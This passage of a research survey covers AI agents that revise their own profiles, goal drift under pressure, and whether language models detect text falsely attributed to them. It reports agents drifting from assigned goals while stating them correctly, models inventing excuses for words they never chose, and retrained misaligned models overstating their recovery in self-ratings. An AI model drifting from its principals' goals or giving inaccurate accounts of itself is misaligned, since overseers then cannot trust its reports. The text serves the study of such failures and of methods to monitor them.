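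Losing a rule can still change what an agent treats as important, judging by its choices. The agent can't discover this drift by checking its conduct against its summary, because the two will agree. Whether models can tell that someone has altered such a text is a separate question. But the agent's user is better off than Marta's interviewer, because if the software has kept the full conversation, she can find the sentence in which she told the agent to wait.

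## AI agents that revise their own descriptions

Some AI agents keep a file describing their own values, limits and goals, which they read at the start of each session and may edit. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* is a starting version of such a file. It lists a few rules, such as not leaking private things into shared spaces. The agent is encouraged to update the file as it learns who it is, and is asked to tell the user about any change.

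Letta makes software for building agents with long-term memory. Its *Memory Blocks* describes a "persona" block that holds the agent's idea of itself. An agent that has said it likes vanilla ice cream can record this in the block, so that it gives the same answer next time. Developers can make a block read-only so that only they can change it.

An agent's profile is part of the text that produces its next action, so editing the profile can change the agent's conduct immediately, whereas a person does not become patient by writing "I am patient" in a diary. The profile also seems to make drift easy to detect, because a developer can save the original and compare it with the current version, much as Marta could compare her old survey form with her present opinion.

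### Twenty-five agents in a desert

In *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied how agents revise a profile when they can always see the original. They placed 25 agents, all run on Claude Haiku 4.5, on a grid with too little water for everyone, and agents that ran out died. On each turn, an agent could take one action, such as moving, trading, talking or attacking.

The characters ranged from a raider who despised mercy to a medic who would not refuse aid to the dying. Each had a fixed initial profile and a current profile that began as a copy of it, and the software showed the agent both on every turn. Agents scored the importance of their new memories. When the total score reached a threshold, the software prompted the agent to decide whether to revise its current profile, with a note that most reflections change nothing.

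The main study had nine runs of up to 300 turns, three at each of three rates of water loss. A second study had three runs of 40 turns, each with a different threshold for reflection. Of the 25 agents, 5 revised their profiles at the lowest threshold, 2 at the middle one and 1 at the highest. The number fell largely because a higher threshold gives agents fewer chances to revise.

When agents changed their moral boundaries, they mostly added to them. Ng and colleagues report results by character type for one run at each rate of water loss, and no type lost boundaries on balance. Nine agents changed their boundaries in the run with the slowest water loss, compared with four in each of the others. This doesn't show that hardship keeps values stable, because agents that die early can't revise anything.

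The ruthless characters gained nine boundaries in the run with the slowest water loss, but that count overstates their moral improvement. After the researchers merged close paraphrases and sorted the rest by content, the net gain in boundaries that protected other agents was only one. Mire, a character who started with no moral boundaries, added five, and only one of them protected anyone else.

The largest group of additions in the main study, 27 of 111, concerned self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Hale, a water trader, revised his profile five times in one run and ended up calling himself "capable of self-deception". Ng and colleagues warn that a revised boundary is not evidence of self-knowledge or of a lasting change in values. The software had prompted the agents to compare two descriptions of themselves and decide whether they had changed,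 which encourages this sort of language.

The researchers measured edits to a text and did not test whether an agent that added a boundary then respected it. They used a single model and had no runs without assigned characters, so they can't tell whether experience or Claude's training softened the ruthless characters. They also never hid the initial profile, and seeing it might restrain an agent or suggest that change is expected.

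### Restoring the old description

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested whether restoring an agent's original description after a change for the worse also restores its old behaviour. The original instructions were to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty, and the edited ones were to be concise and decisive, with few caveats.

GPT-4.1-mini answered five difficult work questions under four conditions. One question was whether to approve a vendor's contract with a vague clause. GPT-4.1 then scored the answers from 1 to 7.

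| Description | Memories | Concise and decisive | Fit with the description in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | Kept | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original, restored after the edit | Kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Restoring the description did not fully reverse the change in the agent's behaviour. The edit had raised its decisiveness score by 5 points, and 3.4 of those points (68%) remained after the restoration. Comparing the restored profile with the original would not have revealed this, because the two were identical.

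One experiment this small is weak evidence. Each average covers five questions, apparently with one answer to each, since every average is a multiple of 0.2. A bigger problem is that users kept asking for quick, confident answers while the agent was accumulating its memories, and one asked it to remember that the team valued speed over completeness. The restored agent may just have been doing what its users wanted. Tallam did not test an agent that kept the original description throughout, which might have stored the same requests and answered just as decisively.

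A larger pilot in the same paper compared 240 answers from two small models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. This time Tallam measured how far each answer was in meaning from the control agent's answer to the same question. On average, the restored agents' answers were nearly 80% as far from the control's as the answers from agents with the edited description and memories.

Tallam concedes that the pilot can't separate lasting effects of the edit from the effect of adding any text. The design seems to rule out lasting effects. The "memories" were a fixed list of 50 technical questions and answers, written in advance, and the models keep nothing between calls. The restored agents therefore received the same text they would have if nobody had edited their description, so the 50 items must have caused the difference.

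The two experiments show that an agent's memories can change its behaviour whatever its profile contains. They don't show that an earlier profile has an effect of its own after it is replaced.

### A profile that the software stopped sending

An unchanged profile also has no effect if the model never receives it. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent named Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, answered its user's greeting as though Paul were somebody else and denied that it could message the user on Discord, the chat service they were using. Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated the incident in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*

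The failure occurred because the software put Paul's persona into the system message when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed. The conversation history, with all of Paul's earlier replies, was still there. Fraile Navarro first suspected that the software's repetitive automatic check-ins had crowded out the persona, but the agent never failed in 46 tests that kept the persona in the system message, including an exact replay of the incident.

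Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault deliberately. None of 20 sessions failed when the software supplied the persona on every turn, but 37 of 40 failed when it supplied the persona only on the first turn. A single automatic check-in was enough to cause the failure. But after a conversation with a person about Paul's life, the agent continued as Paul in all 20 sessions, even without the persona in the system message. Restoring the persona fixed the problem every time he tried it, including in five sessions where the agent had already been treating Paul as somebody else.

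Some of the failures did not show in ordinary chat. When the user contradicted the agent ("I'm reading you on Discord, mate"), it went back to chatting normally in 13 of 37 cases. Fraile Navarro asked agents that had recovered this way, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had received the persona throughout. He revised the rules for sorting the answers after the coders disagreed, but the original rules gave similar results, 0 of 18 and 15 of 17. In another test, where the greeting did not mention Paul's name, ten agents without the persona chatted with no sign of trouble, but all ten called themselves Claude when asked.

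These results come from one model and one piece of software, which its developers have since corrected. They show who the agent takes itself to be, but Fraile Navarro did not test whether an agent that calls itself Claude makes different choices from one that calls itself Paul. The agent calling itself Claude would presumably keep the general norms it learned in training and lose any rules found only in Paul's profile, as agents in Chen's experiments did when compaction removed a rule.

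### Agents that know their goal and don't follow it

An agent can also drift from its instructions while they remain in its context. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund. The system message set a goal, such as maximizing profit. News articles and emails from stakeholders favored an opposing goal, such as reducing carbon emissions, but none contained a direct instruction to change goals.

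The researchers measured drift by comparing each run with one that had no such pressure. If an agent put 80% of its budget into stocks that served its goal in the run without pressure and 60% in the run with it, its drift score was 0.2. When the system message only stated the profit goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Drift fell sharply when the message added that profit was the agent's "one and only goal".

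In a harder version, agents pursued a temporary goal first and then had to return to their main one. Most drifted more when the temporary phase lasted longer. They were also more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy the wrong new ones, so a researcher who looked only at purchases would have missed much of the drift.

When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, drift mostly fell, so distance from the original instruction was not the main problem. Another test suggested that agents were imitating the pattern of their own earlier replies, though most of the correlations in that test were not statistically significant. Unlike Marta, whose present view shapes her memory of the past, these agents seem to be guided by their past conduct.

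Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with newer models. Under pressure alone, these models showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then put the history of GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted, in the newer models' context and had them take over. Several continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal. In a simulated emergency room, most models recovered after the same kind of handover, so the effect depends on the task.

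Some agents stated the right goal but did not pursue it. Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote that profit was now its sole objective and identified two poor investments it could sell. It then kept them because nobody had ordered it to sell, although the system message required it to use all its funds.

The system message did not change in these runs, so comparing the stated goal with the original would have shown a perfect match whether or not the agent had drifted.

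Menon and colleagues also tested what happens when the goal itself changes. After the models had spent 15 steps maximizing profit, the researchers changed the goal in the system message to minimizing emissions, without announcing it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximizing profit. The version of Claude that reasons at length before answering usually switched. In one run, it concluded that it had been "doing the complete opposite of my mandate".

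That was false, because the agent's mandate was profit when it bought those stocks. It assumed its present instructions had always applied. Ross thought people reconstruct their old attitudes in the same way. The agent could have corrected the error from its old system message, but no longer had it.

### Checking behaviour as well as the profile

Asking an agent about itself can help detect drift. Arike and colleagues asked the agent to state its goal at the end of each run, and the answers agreed well with the measured drift. In most runs, GPT-4o mini named a goal that conflicted with its instructions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which drifted least, never did. Fraile Navarro's question about who was speaking separated the two groups of agents almost perfectly. But Qwen3-235B stated its goal correctly while holding the wrong stocks. A wrong answer is therefore good evidence that an agent has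 drifted, but a right answer is only weak evidence that it hasn't. Similarly, people's reports that they had changed party were better evidence than their reports that they hadn't.

A saved original can't help an agent that doesn't receive it, as Paul's case shows. An agent that reads the original may still act on its memories or earlier conduct instead, so someone has to test what it does. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) proposes asking the agent a fixed set of questions at the start and storing a compact code of its answers. Later, the software asks the same questions and raises an alarm if the new code differs from the old one by more than a set amount.

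That amount has to allow for noise. An unchanged agent may word its answers differently each time, just as an unchanged person may circle 3 on Monday and 4 on Thursday. A developer can measure the noise by asking the questions several times on the first day. The questions should also require decisions, such as which stocks to sell, because an agent can describe a goal correctly without following it.

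*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes a system that relies even less on the agent's own account. The model has to log a prediction before it acts, and ordinary code compares the prediction with what happens. The code also stores the agent's plan. When Arjmandi turned off this storage, the share of steps on which the agent departed from the plan rose from 0 to 100%. That figure overstates the effect, because the software still compared the agent's actions with a plan the agent was never shown. The agents completed no level of any game in 52 runs.

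For any agent that can edit its own profile, it is sensible to store its past answers, and compare them with its current behaviour, outside the model. An agent that can also edit the stored answers can pass the check by changing them to match its new behaviour.

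## Whether language models notice altered records of what they said

Storing an agent's past answers helps only as long as they are genuine. Whoever controls the software that sends a language model its text can add a statement the model never made. Researchers often do this in tests, for example to see whether a model will continue misconduct it appears to have begun. The results are hard to interpret if the model can tell that it didn't begin the misconduct.

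### An opinion the model never gave

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested eight models with a procedure much like the one the Lund group used on people:

1. They had GPT-5 write 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as indie games or blockbuster games, in seven wordings each. They left out politics and ethics, because a model might reject an inserted opinion on those topics simply for being objectionable.
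2. They kept only the questions that the model under test answered the same way in all seven wordings. Claude Opus 4.5 had 652 of these.
3. They inserted text in the model's name that argued for the option it had rejected. The text was a whole earlier reply, the opening words of a reply or the start of its reasoning.
4. They let the model continue, and another model judged whether it had moved away from the inserted view.
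5. They asked the model whether somebody else had inserted any of its earlier text. It had to answer at once, without reasoning.

They also put the last question to models about text that nobody had altered, to count false alarms.

Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of the opposing insertions, with the lowest rate for whole earlier replies. It never flagged unaltered text. Its flags were therefore reliable, but a missing flag was weak evidence that the text was unaltered. If half of 1,000 conversations contained a false earlier reply, Opus would flag 45 of those 500 and accept the other 955 conversations, of which 455 (48%) would contain a false reply. Four of the eight models almost never flagged anything.

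How well Opus detected text inserted into its reasoning depended heavily on the question. It did worse when the question didn't mention tampering, and better when the question explained how such insertions work or left room for reasoning. With the most effective questioning, it flagged 95% of the inserted text. But few users would think to ask. In a separate test, 14 models read conversations in which the researchers had replaced some of the assistant's replies. Several models could pick out the replacements when asked, but almost never mentioned one when the user only told them to continue.

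#### Noticing and reverting

Opus often moved away from the inserted view without flagging it, or flagged it and followed it anyway. In 32% to 40% of trials, it did one without the other:

| Inserted text | Flagged, but followed | Not flagged, but not followed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole earlier reply | 4% | 28% |
| Opening words of a reply | 28% | 12% |
| Start of the reasoning | 11% | 25% |

A model can return to its original view without suspecting that the record was altered. Its liking for indie games comes from its weights, so it still tends to favor them when asked, whatever the conversation contains. A company rule that exists only in the conversation isn't in the weights, which is why agents whose summaries lost a rule did not return to following it. These tests therefore provide little evidence about whether a model would recover from a false record of something it had only been told.

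#### What the judgements rested on

When Opus could reason about a false earlier reply, about half of its explanations cited a contradiction between that reply and the answer it had just given. This is introspective comparison with a written record instead of a memory, and Opus concluded that the record was wrong. Opus was right because the researchers had kept only stable preferences. A model whose preferences had changed would find the same contradiction in a genuine record and might reject it, much as some students rejected their own first accounts of the Challenger explosion.

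Other cues had little to do with authorship. When models explained why they had flagged inserted reasoning, they nearly always cited its unusual format, so the high flagging rates may be partly due to how the researchers had to present it. In another test, the software had added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a clue, and its judgements changed considerably when the researchers removed them.

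Gemini and GPT-5.2, when shown records of agents repairing software, were also more likely to claim the work as their own if the repair had succeeded. Greenwald described the same bias in people, though a model that usually succeeds has some reason to guess that successful work is its own. Opus 4.6 denied doing nearly all of the work it was shown, including most of its own successful repairs.

That result makes it hard to interpret the study's finding that Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of conversations in which it appeared to have started serious misconduct. The researchers had no genuine examples of such misconduct by Opus for comparison, so they couldn't tell how often it would have disowned those as well.

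### Replacing a word as the model writes

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested 19 models with publicly available weights by altering their answers as they wrote them. The models answered simple factual questions, such as how many days there are in a week. Each time a model wrote "the", the software replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", and the model continued from there. Each model completed 10,100 trials.

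Cetoli measured surprisal, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. Over the eight tokens after each swap, average surprisal was higher than in an undisturbed answer for all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54. A rise of 0.54 means that the model typically gave each token about 58% of the probability it would otherwise have had (e^−0.54 ≈ 0.58).

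Fewer than 0.1% of the replies said that a word had been substituted. Between 1% and 46%, depending on the model, said that a word was out of place, and most replies became incoherent or fixated on the odd word. Some gave innocent explanations: one model apologized for writing "rowboat" when it had meant to say "That's all!", another said that the user had mistyped the question, and a third said that it had been trying to be playful.

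The rise in surprisal is weaker evidence of self-monitoring than it may seem. Any program that predicts text should become less certain after a nonsense word, whoever wrote the text, and Cetoli did not make the same swaps in somebody else's text. The models with the largest rise also weren't the ones that commented on the swaps most.

The low rate of explicit reports is also limited evidence, because the models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, some in compressed form, and nobody asked them whether anything was wrong. Replacing every "the" is a crude intervention that garbles the model's attempts to comment on it. One model tried to name the substitution, but the software changed that sentence too, so it read "Lantern is replaced with lantern".

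### An intention to check against

A model could more directly detect a statement falsely attributed to it if it kept some trace of what it was going to say. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found such a trace in Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B. When asked to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, the model had largely settled on one before writing its first word. If the researchers then started its answer with a different food, its later predictions became less certain.

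The researchers also told the model to report whether somebody had started its answer for it. To find out how it decided, they replaced the internal results it had computed while reading the user's question with those from a question about a specific food, such as haggis. The model's report changed even when they did this after it had finished its answer. In all eight subject areas, the replacement could make the model deny writing an answer it had written. In the five areas where the model reliably detected an inserted beginning, substituting results that matched the inserted text mostly stopped it from reporting the insertion.

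So the model seems to compare its answer with a stored intention only when it has to give a verdict. The part of the replacement corresponding to surprise had no effect on the verdict. This could help explain why Cetoli's models registered a disturbance without reporting it, though the two studies used different models and different kinds of interference.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this in Claude models. Lindsey asked a model for the first word that came to mind, forced the answer "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model said it was an accident. But if Lindsey had planted the concept of bread in the model's internal states before that answer, the model tended to accept the word as its own and invent a reason for it. Planting an unrelated concept, or planting bread after the answer, didn't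 have this effect. Lindsey calls these abilities highly unreliable. In another test, even the best models noticed a planted concept only about 20% of the time.

#### When only the text remains

A model doesn't carry these intentions from one session to the next, so when software reopens a saved conversation, the model has to compute them again from the text. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model had to secretly choose one of ten numbered options. Every run had the same transcript and therefore the same internal state, so no run contained its own choice, and the later answers were spread over all ten options. When the researchers wrote a secret choice into the model's input, the model gave that option about 99.9% of its answer probability.

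If the same model rereads the user's original question in full, it should arrive at the same intention, and the check could still work. But three things could defeat it:

- The new session may hold only a note such as "I recommended haggis", with no question from which to recompute the intention.
- A retrained or different model would compute its own intention and not that of the model that gave the answer.
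- Where a question left several answers open, rereading it can't show which one the model happened to give.

None of these studies reopened a session to test this. Models retain some recognition of their own text, since each model that Asvin G. and Lindsey compared made more confident predictions when reading its own replies than when reading other models'. A model may still be unable to use that difference to judge whether it wrote a reply.

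*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that language models can't reliably notice such alterations. The researchers altered half of the chains of thought written by four open models, for example by deleting the second half of the text or inserting an irrelevant step. When warned about possible changes, the models did only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing, and often not significantly better. Without a warning, they did no better than chance. They detected changes in another model's reasoning about as well as in their own, so they were probably looking for oddities in the text rather than comparing it with anything they had intended.

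### Compared with choice blindness in people

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran related tests on people and models. Fifty people chose the better of two AI replies and then had to justify their choice, but in 200 cases the screen showed them the reply they had rejected. They missed 91% of the swaps. Fifteen models made the same kind of choice, and the experimenter then calmly thanked them for preferring the reply they had rejected.

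Nine of the models accepted false claims about what they had said at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so between 4% and 33% of the time. For most models, the reasons they had just given were still in the conversation, which made the error easy to catch. When the first answer contained only the choice, without reasons, four models accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every false claim.

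Like people, language models often fail to object to false accounts of their choices, and sometimes give fluent reasons for a choice they never made. But Wu's models still had the true record in their text and only had to reread it, whereas the people saw a false one. People also have a memory of the choice that doesn't depend on the form, even if they use it badly. In the Lund experiments, people's attitudes were still closer to the false answers a week later, while a false statement affects a model only where it remains in the model's text.

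Models and people may make similar excuses without a similar process behind them. Models learn from human text, which is full of apologies for slips and typing errors, so a model can produce a plausible excuse whatever caused the odd word. A person may also fail to object to an altered record because they forgot the choice or didn't look closely, while a model may have nothing to compare the record with, or may compare only when someone asks.

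Language models seem to stick to their earlier answers partly because those answers are labeled as their own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer it could see, but far less so if the experimenters said that another model had given it. An inserted answer labeled as the model's own would presumably have the same effect.

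### Whether models can predict their own change

A model that could foresee how further training would change it would need less help from old records. To foresee this, it would first have to be able to describe its current behavior, and Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found in *Strangers to Themselves* that models do this poorly. They asked 12 models to predict how often each would do things like abandon a correct answer under pressure, then compared the predictions with what the models did.

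| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Model's prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Model's prediction about itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Model's prediction about AI agents in general, from the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, from the same questions | 0.35 |

The models seem to apply a general theory of how AI assistants behave to themselves, as Ross thought people apply general theories of stability and change. They also predicted less harmful behaviour when the question was about them than when it was about AI agents in general.

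Blandfort and Pawar then trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviour in the records, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports a better result for models that had first learned to predict their own behaviour. After further training changed that behaviour, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mostly predicted the new behaviour rather than the old, while the results for GPT-3.5 were weak. With more of this further training, models lost the ability to predict themselves.

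Models can also report some changes that nobody described to them. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained versions of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made them more harmful in general, and then retrained them on correct examples (*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*). The models' ratings of their own harmfulness rose and fell with how harmfully they behaved, with a correlation of 0.79 across 15 versions.

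The self-ratings overstated the recovery, though. In the trivia models, measured harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43 after retraining, on a scale from 0 to 1, while self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, partly because the researchers scored only the most harmful of ten answers to each question. But models with no extra training scored near zero on both, so the retrained models rated themselves as nearly recovered when their measured harmfulness had fallen by less than half.

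Other researchers train an add-on module to draw such reports out. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a module that makes models report behaviours deliberately trained into them. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, extended this to unintended side effects. They measured how 213 retrained models differed in safety from their originals and trained the module to report whether a model had become safer or riskier. It also worked, to some extent, on models and kinds of harm that were not in its training data. Since the module was trained on measured changes, its success doesn't show that a model could notice them unaided.

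All of these models reported on themselves after the training. Molouki and colleagues asked students how they would change over the coming months, but none of these studies asked a model beforehand how the training would change it. Such a test would be easier to run on models than on people, because developers can keep a copy of the model from before the training and ask both versions the same questions. They could also ask the old version how the same training would change AI models in general, to see whether its forecast about itself was specific to itself.
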